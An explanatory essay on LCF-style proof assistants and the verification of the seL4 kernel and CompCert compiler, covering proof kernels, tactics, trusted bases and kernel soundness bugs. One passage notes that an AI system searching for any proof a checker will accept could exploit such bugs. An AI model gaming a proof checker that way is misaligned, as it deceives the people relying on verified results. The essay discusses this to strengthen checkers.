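# LCF-style proof assistants and the verification of seL4 and CompCert

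## What does it mean to verify a kernel or a compiler with a proof assistant?

A proof assistant is a program that checks each step of a proof as a person writes it. Mathematicians use proof assistants for proofs too long to check reliably by eye, and computer scientists use them for proofs about software. Two software proofs from the 2000s have become the standard examples. A team in Sydney verified seL4, an operating-system kernel, with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Xavier Leroy and colleagues at the French research institute Inria verified CompCert, a C compiler, with Coq (renamed Rocq in 2025). Both proof assistants descend from LCF, which Robin Milner built in the early 1970s.

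People often attribute the timing of the two results more to the maturity of the tools than to any new theory. Judging that explanation requires some understanding of what a proof about a program is and what it depends on.

### Proof and testing

Formally verifying a program means proving that it meets its specification for every possible input. The specification is a precise statement of what the program should do. Testing also compares a program with some idea of correct behaviour, but only on the inputs somebody tries.

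Take this function in the programming language Java, which finds the midpoint between two positions in a list:

```
static int midpoint(int low, int high)
{
    int sum = low + high;
    return sum / 2;
}
```

Suppose a Java function averages two integers by adding them and halving the sum, rounding down. A tester tries 0 and 10 and gets 5, tries 3 and 4 and gets 3, then tries a few hundred more pairs and finds nothing wrong. But a Java int cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Given 1,500,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the sum exceeds this limit and wraps round to a negative number, so the function returns −397,483,648 instead of 1,750,000,000.

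Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described how the same faulty line sat in Java's standard library for about nine years, in a search routine Bloch had written, until it broke somebody's program. The line causes trouble only in lists of roughly a billion elements or more, and few people were testing with lists that long. Testing every pair with 0 ≤ low ≤ high would have exposed the bug, but there are about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ such pairs, so the test would take 73 years at a billion pairs a second.

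A proof covers every pair of low and high at once. The specification is that whenever 0 ≤ low ≤ high, the result equals (low + high) / 2 rounded down, where "+" means ordinary addition on unlimited whole numbers. Proving this requires showing, at the third line, that low + high never exceeds 2³¹ − 1. That doesn't follow from 0 ≤ low ≤ high, so the proof fails at the line that contains the bug. If the programmer returns `low + (high - low) / 2` instead, the proof succeeds, because high − low lies between 0 and high, and adding half of it to low gives at most high, so no step can overflow.

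Bloch traced the bug back to *Programming Pearls*, a 1986 book by Jon Bentley, who had proved the routine correct by hand before testing it. The proof assumed that the line computes the average of two numbers, which is true for whole numbers in mathematics but not in a computer. So a proof can also miss a bug if it is about something slightly different from the program that runs.

### The parts of a proof assistant

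Every proof assistant has a logic, which consists of a formal language for definitions and theorems and the rules for deriving one theorem from others. Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic, in which statements can range over functions and sets as well as numbers. Coq uses a type theory called the Calculus of Inductive Constructions, in which a proof is a kind of program.

The proof kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that is solely responsible for accepting theorems. Its steps are tiny, so users rarely deal with it directly. They work instead with tactics, which are programs that reduce a goal to simpler goals and can justify the reduction with steps that the proof kernel checks. The text a user writes to direct the proof is called a proof script, and the size of a proof is usually measured in lines of script.

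Automation means procedures that find proofs, or parts of proofs, without step-by-step direction. A library is a collection of definitions and proved theorems that later proofs reuse. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, gives a small example that includes most of these parts. The theorem states that appending the empty list to any list gives back the same list, and the whole Isabelle/HOL proof script is `by (induct xs) auto`. The tactic `induct` splits the goal into a case for the empty list and a case for a list with one more element. Then `auto`, an automated procedure, proves both cases using facts about lists from the library.

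Coq turns a proof script into a proof term, a data object that records the complete proof, and its proof kernel then checks that term. Isabelle/HOL normally checks each step as it happens and keeps no full record. Strictly speaking, "LCF-style" refers to Isabelle and the HOL family, which includes HOL4 and HOL Light. In these systems every theorem, however someone found it, must pass through a small proof kernel. More broadly, the term also covers Coq.

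"Kernel" has a second, unrelated meaning: the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. A fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. A microkernel is a very small kernel of this kind.

### What the two teams proved

seL4 is a microkernel of about 8,700 lines of C, with a little assembly code. It leaves jobs such as driving devices to ordinary programs that run on top of it. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a proof that the C code refines an abstract specification, which describes the effect of each request that a program can make without describing how the code carries it out. Refinement means that the abstract description allows everything the detailed system can do. It follows, given the assumptions of the proof, that the microkernel never crashes and never enters an infinite loop, whatever the programs above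 it do, including malicious ones.

CompCert translates a large subset of C into assembly code. Its specification, semantic preservation, requires the compiled code to behave only as the source program allows. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), Leroy writes S ⇓ B for "program S runs with observable behaviour B", where B covers whether the program ends and all its input and output. The theorem is that if the compiler turns S into compiled code T without reporting an error, and S ⇓ B, then T ⇓ B. It does not cover programs that "go wrong", for instance by reading past the end of an array. As Leroy points out, a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so ordinary testing is needed to check whether CompCert accepts the programs people care about.

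Both programs have held up well since. Ringer and colleagues report that Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs to expose compiler bugs, found 79 bugs in the compiler GCC and 202 in LLVM, but none in the verified parts of CompCert. In March 2026 the CompCert project announced that the compiler had qualified for use on software for a flight computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defect in its verified code since 2009. This is the project's own count, but the same developers did find defects over those years in every class of code that the proof leaves out, such as the code that starts the system.

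According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, tests and student projects found 16 bugs in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. The comparison is unfair to testing, because nobody had tried to test the code exhaustively. Still, Klein and colleagues note that many of the 144 were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, which one would expect tests to be good at catching.

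### The trusted base

Bentley's proof failed in how it represented the machine in logic. Klein's *Operating System Verification* (2009) lists four places where a verification can fail. The proof itself may be faulty, or there may be a mistake in translating one of three informal things into logic, namely what the users want, how the designers think the system works, and the physical system. The trusted base is everything that must be right for the result to hold but has not been proved.

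The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the C compiler, the assembly code, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware were correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that on some processor types, automatic tools now check the compiler's output against the C code, so a user need not trust the compiler. The proofs still assume that the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware are correct.

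Leroy's list of what must be trusted in CompCert contains the formal definitions of C and of the assembly language, the unproved parts of the compiler (including the parser), the software that turns Coq functions into a running program, and Coq itself. He worried least about Coq and most about the formal definitions. Later experience mostly supports that ordering. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq, but think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would hit one by accident in a way that hid a wrong translation. The errors they describe in CompCert tend to be near the boundary of what the proof covers. In one, a C program declared two variables with the same name, and CompCert looked up the size of the wrong one and reserved three bytes where the C standard requires four. The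 theorem still held, because the verified part of the compiler correctly translated the program it received, which differed slightly from the one in the source file.

*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, a 2026 paper on control software for nuclear plants, describes compiling with CompCert while avoiding all of its extensions that lack a proof.

Even with a perfect trusted base, a proof shows only that the code matches its specification, and the specification may be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could describe their result as a proof that the code has exactly the bugs of the specification. They reply that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code in the same notation and uses simpler concepts, which makes it easier to reason about. They add that the proof rules out whole classes of bugs in any case. The seL4 developers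 still test verified code, partly to find out whether the specification describes what they wanted.

The problem is more serious for some programs than for others. The midpoint function has a one-line specification that nobody would dispute. Morrisett observed in *Technical Perspective* (2009), a commentary on Leroy's paper, that a compiler also has a fairly clean specification, because its output should behave like its input. It is much less clear what "correct" would mean for an operating system or a web browser, and Morrisett thought specification might be the field's biggest challenge.

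### A claim about tools, in a form that can fail

In 2005, before these results, Tuch, Klein and Heiser argued in *OS Verification -- Now!* that full verification of an operating-system kernel was within reach because theorem-proving tools had matured and kernels had become smaller. They wrote that earlier attempts had stopped at the design level because the tools were rudimentary. Leroy later called his own tools far from perfect but "good enough to achieve the goal", and added that only elementary methods had been necessary. A 2016 award citation, quoted by Ringer and colleagues, credits CompCert with a convincing case that theorem-proving technology is "mature enough" for realistic systems.

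None of this is independent evidence. Tuch and colleagues were arguing for a project they wanted to carry out. The award citation infers that the tools were mature from CompCert's success, so using their maturity to explain that success would be circular. "Mature" has to mean something that could have been checked before anyone knew how the projects would end.

If mature tools were a precondition for verifying seL4 and CompCert, the same people with the same ideas would have failed with the tools of twenty years earlier, though good tools need not have been enough on their own. Earlier attempts should then have failed for lack of tools, and not mainly because the money ran out or the system was too big. The two projects should also have relied on features that were new at the time. If their proof scripts mostly use features already available in 1985, the claim is doubtful. Features that a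 team had to build for itself along the way are ambiguous evidence at best, since the tools were evidently not mature in that respect when the work began. Finally, the projects should have needed little new theory, because a team that first had to invent a logic, or a mathematical account of how C programs use memory, needed more than better tools.

There are several rival explanations. One is new theory. Klein and colleagues count an exact formal account of a large part of C among their project's achievements. Another is faster computers. Checking a large proof takes processor time and memory, and perhaps an old proof assistant would have done just as well on a new machine. A third is that the systems had become smaller, which is half of what Tuch and colleagues said in 2005, when they were looking at a microkernel of about 10,000 lines.

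Writing software with proof in mind may also help explain these successes. The seL4 team designed its microkernel to make the proof easier, for example by keeping interrupts mostly disabled while it runs, and Leroy wrote the verified parts of CompCert in Coq's own programming language so that he could reason about them directly. The last possible explanation is money and people. Verification is expensive, with effort reported in person-years (one person's work for one year). Morrisett suggests that economics may have been the main reason it was neglected for so long, because software companies in the 1980s and 1990s cared more about releasing products quickly than about correctness. Klein also credits people, along with methods and tools, with bringing the goals of the 1970s within reach.

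## How does the LCF design let anyone add proof procedures without risking false theorems?

The LCF design makes it safe for anyone to add proof procedures, because a mistake in a new procedure cannot produce a false theorem. The design dates from the 1970s, so people could safely keep extending the tools in the thirty years before the proofs of seL4 and CompCert, but it cannot by itself explain why those proofs came so much later.

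### Theorems as an abstract type

Robin Milner's first system, Stanford LCF (1972), checked proofs in Dana Scott's Logic for Computable Functions (LCF). A user stated a goal and split it into subgoals with a fixed set of commands, until a built-in simplifier could prove them. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes two problems with this system. It stored every proof in full, so the available memory limited the size of proofs. Users also couldn't easily add their own commands, because the rules of the logic were part of the code for the existing commands.

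Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and solved both problems in a new system, Edinburgh LCF. He and his colleagues designed a programming language for it, ML (short for "metalanguage"), which has abstract types. A program can create values of an abstract type only by calling a fixed list of functions. Milner made theorems an abstract type, `thm`, and put the axioms and inference rules of the logic on the list. With only five rules, and in modern notation, the list might look like this:

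```
signature THM = sig
  type thm
  val ASSUME    : term -> thm
  val CONJUNCT1 : thm -> thm
  val CONJUNCT2 : thm -> thm
  val CONJ      : thm -> thm -> thm
  val DISCH     : term -> thm -> thm
end
```

A `term` here is a formula, true or false, and a program can build any term. A `thm` is a proved formula together with the assumptions it depends on, and "P ⊢ Q" means that Q follows from the assumption P. No function on the list turns an arbitrary term into the theorem that the term is true. `ASSUME` comes closest, but given P it returns only P ⊢ P, which holds even if P is false. The other four take existing theorems and return new ones.

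ML's type checker rejects any program that makes a `thm` without using the inference rules. Every `thm` therefore comes from a chain of inference rules, and if the rules are sound, it is a theorem. This is true however complicated or badly written the rest of the program is.

The same guarantee removed the need to store proofs. If a theorem can only have come from correct steps, nobody needs a record of the steps to trust it. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the earlier parts of a proof to make room for the later ones. The system's 1979 manual, quoted in Paulson's *50 years of proof assistants*, calls not having to store proofs an important practical gain, "since large proofs tended to clog up the working space". In *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel (2019) think the saving matters as much now, because proofs have grown along with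 memory. By Paulson's definition, Stanford LCF was not an LCF-style proof assistant, because it had no abstract type of theorems.

### One proof, forwards and backwards

In HOL4, a close descendant of Edinburgh LCF, a forward proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" takes five calls to the proof kernel. The comment on each line shows the theorem returned.

```
val th1 = ASSUME ``A /\ B``;      (* A ∧ B ⊢ A ∧ B    *)
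val th2 = CONJUNCT2 th1;          (* A ∧ B ⊢ B        *)
val th3 = CONJUNCT1 th1;          (* A ∧ B ⊢ A        *)
val th4 = CONJ th2 th3;           (* A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A    *)
val th5 = DISCH ``A /\ B`` th4;   (* ⊢ A ∧ B ⟹ B ∧ A *)
```

`CONJUNCT1` and `CONJUNCT2` extract the two halves of an "and", `CONJ` joins two theorems with "and", and `DISCH` moves an assumption into the statement as the "if" part of an implication. Calling `CONJUNCT1` on a theorem that isn't an "and" raises an error.

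Forward proof requires knowing in advance which small facts will be useful. People usually find it easier to start from the goal and ask what would be enough to prove it, and tactics support this. A tactic is an ML function outside the abstract type. It takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals, plus a second function, the justification, which should turn theorems for the subgoals into a theorem for the goal. The same proof with tactics goes like this:

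| Goal | Tactic | Subgoals | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B ⟹ B ∧ A | `DISCH_TAC` | B ∧ A, assuming A ∧ B | apply `DISCH` |
| B ∧ A, assuming A ∧ B | `CONJ_TAC` | B, assuming A ∧ B; and A, assuming A ∧ B | apply `CONJ` |
| B, assuming A ∧ B | `ACCEPT_TAC (CONJUNCT2 th1)` | none | return A ∧ B ⊢ B |
| A, assuming A ∧ B | `ACCEPT_TAC (CONJUNCT1 th1)` | none | return A ∧ B ⊢ A |

No subgoals remain at this point, but HOL4 has not yet produced a theorem. It now runs the justifications from the bottom of the table upwards. The last two rows give A ∧ B ⊢ B and A ∧ B ⊢ A, `CONJ` joins them into A ∧ B ⊢ B ∧ A, and `DISCH` produces the theorem. Including the `ASSUME` that made `th1`, these are the same five calls as before.

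Suppose a faulty version of `CONJ_TAC` forgets the second half of an "and", so that it reduces P ∧ Q to the single subgoal P. Its justification takes the theorem for P and joins it to itself. A user tries to prove A ⟹ A ∧ B, which is false when A is true and B isn't. `DISCH_TAC` leaves A ∧ B to prove, assuming A. The faulty tactic reduces that to A, which is one of the assumptions, so the user proves it at once and no subgoals remain. But when the justifications run, the proof kernel produces A ⊢ A, then A ⊢ A ∧ A, then ⊢ A ⟹ A ∧ A, which is true but isn't the theorem the user wanted. The justification could also have raised an error or run forever, but it could not have returned ⊢ A ⟹ A ∧ B, because no sequence of sound rules can derive it. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson, 2012) says that such tactics waste the user's time without harming soundness.

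Since tactics are ordinary functions, other functions can combine them. Milner called these operators tacticals:

- `t1 THEN t2` applies t1, then applies t2 to every subgoal that t1 leaves.
- `t1 ORELSE t2` tries t1, and tries t2 if t1 fails.
- `REPEAT t` applies t over and over, on each new subgoal, until it fails.

`REPEAT CONJ_TAC`, for instance, breaks a goal made of ten statements joined by "and" into ten subgoals. The whole proof in the table becomes one tactic:

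```
DISCH_TAC THEN CONJ_TAC THEN
(ACCEPT_TAC (CONJUNCT2 th1) ORELSE ACCEPT_TAC (CONJUNCT1 th1))
```

The first alternative works on the subgoal B. It fails on the subgoal A because `CONJUNCT2 th1` proves B, so the procedure uses the second alternative. A search procedure built this way can be useful even if most of its attempts fail.

Even built-in tools could move out of the trusted code. Edinburgh LCF still had a large simplifier among its primitives, and Paulson, while working on the next version in Cambridge in the early 1980s, rewrote it as a procedure that derives its results from the basic rules. Paulson and colleagues note that this approach makes proof procedures harder to write. For example, a procedure that can tell whether an arithmetic formula is true must also derive the theorem using the proof kernel's rules.

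### HOL4, Isabelle and Coq

HOL4 follows Milner's design most directly, with each inference rule an ML function. Users of LCF had introduced new types and constants by asserting axioms about them, and nothing prevented the axioms from contradicting each other. The HOL family early on added a check to the proof kernel, which accepts a definition only if it has a form that cannot introduce a contradiction. Makarius Wenzel, one of Isabelle's developers, regards the checked definitions in HOL88, a 1988 version of the system, as a significant step beyond the original LCF approach.

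Isabelle keeps the abstract type but stores inference rules as data. The rule behind `CONJ` becomes the statement "if A, and if B, then A ∧ B", with A and B as blanks to fill in. The proof kernel implements a small general logic, called a logical framework. Its main operation is to join such statements by unification, which fills in the blanks so that the conclusion of one statement matches a condition of another.

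An unfinished proof in Isabelle is itself a theorem. For example, a proof of the goal "A ∧ B implies B ∧ A", abbreviated C, starts from the trivial theorem "if C, then C". Combining this with the rule for implication gives "if B ∧ A follows from A ∧ B, then C". The rule for "and" turns this into "if B follows from A ∧ B, and A follows from A ∧ B, then C". Once both conditions are proved, the theorem is simply C. Because every stage is a theorem, there is no separate justification function that could be wrong. Paulson lists the elimination of invalid tactics among the benefits.

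Users can also declare a new logic without changing the proof kernel. Isabelle/HOL and set theory are both declared this way. But if a user declares an unsound rule, the resulting logic is unsound.

Coq takes a different route. In its type theory a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. Here is a complete proof that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A:

```
fun h : A /\ B => conj (proj2 h) (proj1 h)
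```

This function takes a proof h of A ∧ B, extracts the second half and the first half, and pairs them in that order. Its operations match the five calls in HOL4, with `fun h` corresponding to both `ASSUME` and `DISCH`. Tactics normally build such proof terms, and the proof kernel type-checks the finished term from scratch. If a faulty tactic paired the halves in the wrong order, the term would have the type A ∧ B → A ∧ B, and the kernel would reject it as a proof of the original statement.

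The proof term contains the whole proof, so a program written by somebody else can check it too. De Bruijn's criterion requires a proof assistant to produce proofs that a small, independent program can check. It is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the proof assistant Automath in the late 1960s. HOL4 and Isabelle normally discard the proof steps, so their users must trust the program that carried them out.

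Coq is LCF-style in that a small kernel makes the final check on proofs and tactics remain outside it. It is not LCF-style in the strict sense, because it doesn't use Milner's abstract type to avoid storing proofs. The two systems are also linked historically. Gérard Huet, later one of Coq's creators, ported the Edinburgh LCF code to other versions of the language Lisp in the early 1980s and developed it jointly with Paulson.

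### Errors that a sound proof kernel lets through

Schmalz (2012) asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether any proof assistant gave stronger guarantees than Isabelle/HOL, and whether the difference mattered in practice. Paulson replied that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug, which lets a proof assistant accept a false theorem. He said he had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties.

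Axioms are the easiest of these to detect. All the systems let a user assert an axiom without proof, and if the axioms contradict each other, every statement becomes provable. Coq's command `Print Assumptions` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. A post on the Rocq forum, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, recommends running it because an unproved lemma may be hidden deep in a development. Isabelle similarly tracks theorems that come from "oracles", outside programs whose answers it accepts without proof.

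Definitions and notation are harder to check. Someone can define "+" as something other than addition and then validly prove a line that reads 2 + 2 = 5. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, built seven small files for Lean, a newer proof assistant whose logic is a dialect of Coq's. Listing the axioms exposed two tricks, and rechecking the file exposed another. Three more used misleading definitions or types and passed every automatic check, including one by a separately written proof kernel, so only a person reading the definitions could catch them.

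The statement itself may also be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and all n ≥ 3. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes it false. This error would soon come to light because nobody could prove the statement, but a wrong statement that happens to be true can be proved, so the error can go unnoticed. Of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, although OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

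Even when a theorem is stated correctly in a proof assistant, a checked proof of it may not show that an argument on paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a Lean proof may establish the theorem by a different argument from the one it supposedly translates.

### Bugs in the proof kernel

People have found soundness bugs in most proof kernels. An early one was in HOL's checked definitions, which had seemed obviously correct to their designers. Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones found it independently. The statement "any two things of type α are equal", where α stands for any type, is true of a type with one member and false of a type with two. The first versions of HOL let a user define a constant c as an abbreviation for this statement, although c itself does not mention α. Substituting each of the two types for α then proves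 that c is both true and false. The developers fixed the bug by adding a condition on type variables, and Andrew Pitts checked the repaired principles with a proof on paper.

The best-known recent case of a kernel bug is in Lean. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1 eventually. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof exploited an error in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. An inductive type is a data type defined by the ways of building its members. It is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, as when each branching point of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. When processing such a definition, Lean's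 kernel generated an auxiliary type and dropped some parameters without checking them. A meaningless expression in one of those positions was enough to prove False, from which any statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example on 28 July, and the developers had a fix one hour after the report.

The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker for Lean written in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but it had an unrelated one that the disproof also exploited. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week earlier, but Kumar used a version that still contained it.

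Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He took this as evidence against keeping proof terms, which he compared to a spare car towed on a trailer that turns out not to work either when the first car breaks down.

His other argument seems stronger. Coq and Lean have inductive types and recursion built into their proof kernels. In HOL and Isabelle/HOL, a program outside the kernel constructs each new data type from existing ones and proves that it has the right properties. This program is laborious to write, but a mistake in it can only make the construction fail. The Collatz bug was in the kind of code that HOL's kernel does not contain. Paulson recommends HOL4 or HOL Light to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and concedes that Isabelle has had more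 bugs than those two, though still few.

Later events partly contradicted him. Two days afterwards, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system to find several more mistakes in Lean's proof kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. In September the release notes from Lean (2026) described three more ways to prove False, again found by Selsam with OpenAI's models. Nanoda accepted one of these false proofs. So independent checkers do catch errors, but their mistakes can overlap with the kernel's.

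One of the September bugs was in Lean's memory management rather than its logic. Lean counts the references to each object in memory with a 32-bit number. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the count overflow, corrupt the memory and obtain a proof of False. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited another fault outside the proof kernel, in Lean's function for cutting up strings of text, to make Lean 4.33.1 display a worthless proof as correct.

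All three September exploits needed specially constructed input that ordinary proof work would not produce, and normal use would not have triggered the Collatz bug either. Monniaux and Boulmé similarly think CompCert's developers are very unlikely to hit such a bug by accident, and the same should hold for the seL4 team. The risk is greater when the proof comes from a person or AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept.

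It also shows a limit of Milner's protection. An abstract type guards against mistakes by other code in the same program, but hostile code can bypass it by writing directly to the program's memory. De Moura argues for proof terms because they can be checked in a separate process, which the code that produced them can't interfere with.

### Verified checkers

If a proof kernel is a small program with a precise specification, people can verify it like any other program. Candle is a version of HOL Light built on CakeML, a verified ML compiler. Its developers used HOL4 to prove Candle sound down to the machine code, and Paulson calls it the ultimate choice for soundness. MetaRocq formalizes Coq's type theory in Coq and includes a type checker proved correct for most of the logic.

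Both need assumptions. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so MetaRocq's developers assume that every well-typed computation in Coq's logic terminates. Another way to justify the logic is to relate it to the set theory that mathematicians already trust. A 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, cited by Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, showed how to translate standard set theory into a logic of Coq's kind, and a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets.

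In October 2026 Lean's developers began shipping four additional proof kernels with the system (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, has a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out a proof of False if the set theory is consistent. A second, con-ron, is a Rust translation of con-leche, with a proof that it follows the same checking algorithm. Running both guards against faults in Lean's compiler and memory management, because Rust's are unlikely to have the same ones. Partial verification would not have been enough. An earlier project, lean4lean, had copied its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, and it contained the Collatz bug because its proof did not yet cover that part.

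Using the official proof kernel to check the proof about con-leche is somewhat circular. A flaw in con-leche could have gone undetected only if the proof relied on a remaining bug in the official kernel. That is very unlikely to happen by accident, but it is a little harder to dismiss here because Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the proof, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner.

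## What could these tools do by 2005 that they could not do in 1985?

In 1985 Cambridge LCF, then the newest system in the family, had no decimal notation, so a user could not write 2 + 2 = 4. It also had no negative numbers, so anyone who wanted to prove something about a function on integers, such as Bloch's midpoint function, would have had to define the integers first. By 2005 people had used related systems to check proofs of the four colour theorem and the prime number theorem, and to verify the design of a commercial processor.

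The tools lacked arithmetic even though the theory for it already existed. Users of Automath had formalised the real numbers in the 1970s, and Paulson recalls that the LCF community knew this but didn't seem to want the reals. Most of the changes over the next twenty years were definitions, libraries and tools that somebody could in principle have written earlier.

### From Cambridge LCF to HOL4, Isabelle/HOL and Coq

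Edinburgh LCF's logic had "for all", "and" and "implies", but not "or" or "there exists", and the system supplied tactics only for "for all". Users kept track of unfinished subgoals by hand, under names like `g_2_1_3`. Between 1982 and about 1985 Paulson, working with Huet, turned Edinburgh LCF into Cambridge LCF. They completed the logic, compiled ML so that it ran about twenty times faster, and added a package that managed the subgoals. Many of the new tactics came from Avra Cohn, probably the first user of Edinburgh LCF. Paulson then used Cambridge LCF to verify a unification algorithm in a proof with 36 inductions. Cohn and Milner's proof about a parsing algorithm, an earlier showpiece, had needed only one induction.

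Paulson (2022) says in *Memories* that nobody cared about Cambridge LCF because its logic had gone out of fashion, but other systems reused its code. To verify hardware, Gordon made the first version of HOL by changing Cambridge LCF's logic to higher-order logic while keeping as much of the program as possible. He kept LCF's unusual substitution rule as a basic rule of the new logic because the existing code for it was fast.

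HOL dates from 1986, and a consolidated release, HOL88, followed two years later. Konrad Slind then rewrote the system in Standard ML as HOL90. HOL4 descends from HOL90 through a version called hol98, according to 2004 slides from National ICT Australia, where the seL4 team worked. HOL Light is a separate branch, which John Harrison and Slind redesigned around a simpler logic.

Isabelle reused ideas more than code. Paulson began writing it in Standard ML in 1986, keeping Milner's abstract type and making Cohn's way of chaining implications a core principle. At first it could not express higher-order logic, because its rules could not refer to types. Tobias Nipkow solved this problem. Paulson and colleagues date the first Isabelle/HOL to 1991, when HOL already had over 80 projects around the world. Some timelines give 1993, which can't be the first release and probably marks a later version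 that was ready for wider use.

Thierry Coquand and Huet started the first implementation of Coq in 1984, and the name "Coq" dates from the end of 1989, when the team was building inductive types into the logic. That logic drew more on Automath and the type theories of Per Martin-Löf and Jean-Yves Girard than on LCF. But according to Coq's own history, the prototype used a version of ML adapted from Edinburgh LCF as its programming language, and its tactics worked in the LCF style. In 1992 the developers moved Coq to Caml Light, a newer version of ML by Xavier Leroy, who later wrote CompCert, and Damien Doligez.

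### Defining a language in a few lines

Anyone who wants to verify a compiler must first define the programs it compiles. Here is a tiny language of sums, in current Isabelle/HOL notation:

```
datatype exp = Num int | Plus exp exp

fun eval :: "exp ⇒ int" where
  "eval (Num n) = n"
| "eval (Plus a b) = eval a + eval b"
```

The first line defines an expression as either a number or the sum of two expressions. The system derives an induction rule from this definition. The rule states that a property holds for every expression if it holds for every `Num n`, and if it holds for `Plus a b` whenever it holds for `a` and `b`. Tom Melham wrote the HOL package that derives these rules in the late 1980s. Gordon thinks this package did the most to change HOL's reputation from a hardware verification system to a general-purpose one.

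A proof assistant can't accept every recursive equation, since f(n) = f(n) + 1 would imply 0 = 1. The function `eval` is easy to justify because it calls itself only on the immediate parts of its input. Quicksort is harder because it calls itself on shorter lists that aren't parts of the original list. In the 1990s Slind wrote a tool for both HOL and Isabelle/HOL that accepts a recursive function once there is a proof that its input gets smaller by some measure at every recursive call.

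A function like `eval` cannot describe programs that may run forever, because it would have no answer to return if they did. An inductive definition instead describes their behaviour by rules, such as "if a ⇓ m and b ⇓ n, then Plus a b ⇓ m + n", and nothing holds unless it follows from the rules. Melham added support for these definitions to HOL and Paulson added it to Isabelle, while in Coq they are part of the logic. Paulson used them to verify cryptographic protocols, with rules that describe every message an honest user or an attacker could send. Gordon estimated that defining a programming language inside HOL had once taken weeks or months, but often took hours or days with these packages.

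Records group several values under named fields. Wenzel and Wolfgang Naraschewski added them to Isabelle in 1998, and Amokrane Saïbi added them to Coq. Records are well suited to representing the state of a machine, which might have one field for memory and another for the program counter. The user can change one field without restating the others.

### Harrison's real numbers

In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to make small errors in division, and the recall cost the company nearly half a billion dollars. Harrison, a student of Gordon's, submitted a thesis on verifying floating-point arithmetic in June 1996. The Pentium bug probably gave an urgent application to work he had already begun, since his paper on constructing the real numbers in HOL also dates from 1994. Paulson, who examined the thesis, presents it more simply as a response to the bug.

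Harrison's thesis built up the real numbers and a large part of analysis, including limits, differentiation, integration and functions such as sine and logarithm. It also gave HOL binary numerals, which can write 2³¹ in 32 digits instead of the roughly two billion symbols needed to count up to it from 0. Harrison added procedures for calculating with numerals and for proving algebraic facts about real numbers, along with tools for comparing a floating-point algorithm with the IEEE standard, which defines the correct answers.

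A floating-point proof needs all of this. The specification of division, for instance, says that the result is the true quotient, correctly rounded. Stating it requires real numbers, and proving that an algorithm meets it requires bounds on the rounding error at each step. A user in 1985 would have had to define negative numbers before starting on such a proof.

### Languages for writing proofs

Proof scripts written in ML were hard to read, and Paulson and colleagues compare following them to blindfold chess. For example, the tactic proof of A ∧ B ⟹ B ∧ A in HOL4 does not state the intermediate goal B ∧ A, so a reader has to run the script, or imagine running it, to know what each tactic is working on.

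Wenzel's Isar language, which appeared in Isabelle in 1999, puts the intermediate statements into the text:

```
lemma "A ∧ B ⟶ B ∧ A"
proof
  assume both: "A ∧ B"
  show "B ∧ A"
  proof
    from both show B ..
    from both show A ..
  qed
qed
```

The two dots tell Isabelle to find the obvious rule. In a proof this small the extra text is a nuisance, but long tactic proofs could accumulate several dozen assumptions, and the running time of automatic procedures could grow exponentially with their number. Isar lets the user name an assumption and use it only where it matters. A reader can also see where a proof breaks when somebody changes a definition. However, no other proof assistant has adopted Isar as a whole, and the CompCert proof doesn't use it, so it can't have been necessary for large verifications in general.

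Coq's developers replaced ML for most users in another way. David Delahaye's tactic language, Ltac, came with version 7.0 in 2001 and let people write new tactics directly in their Coq files. In current notation:

```
Ltac break_ands :=
  repeat match goal with
  | H : _ /\ _ |- _ => destruct H
  | |- _ /\ _       => split
  end.
```

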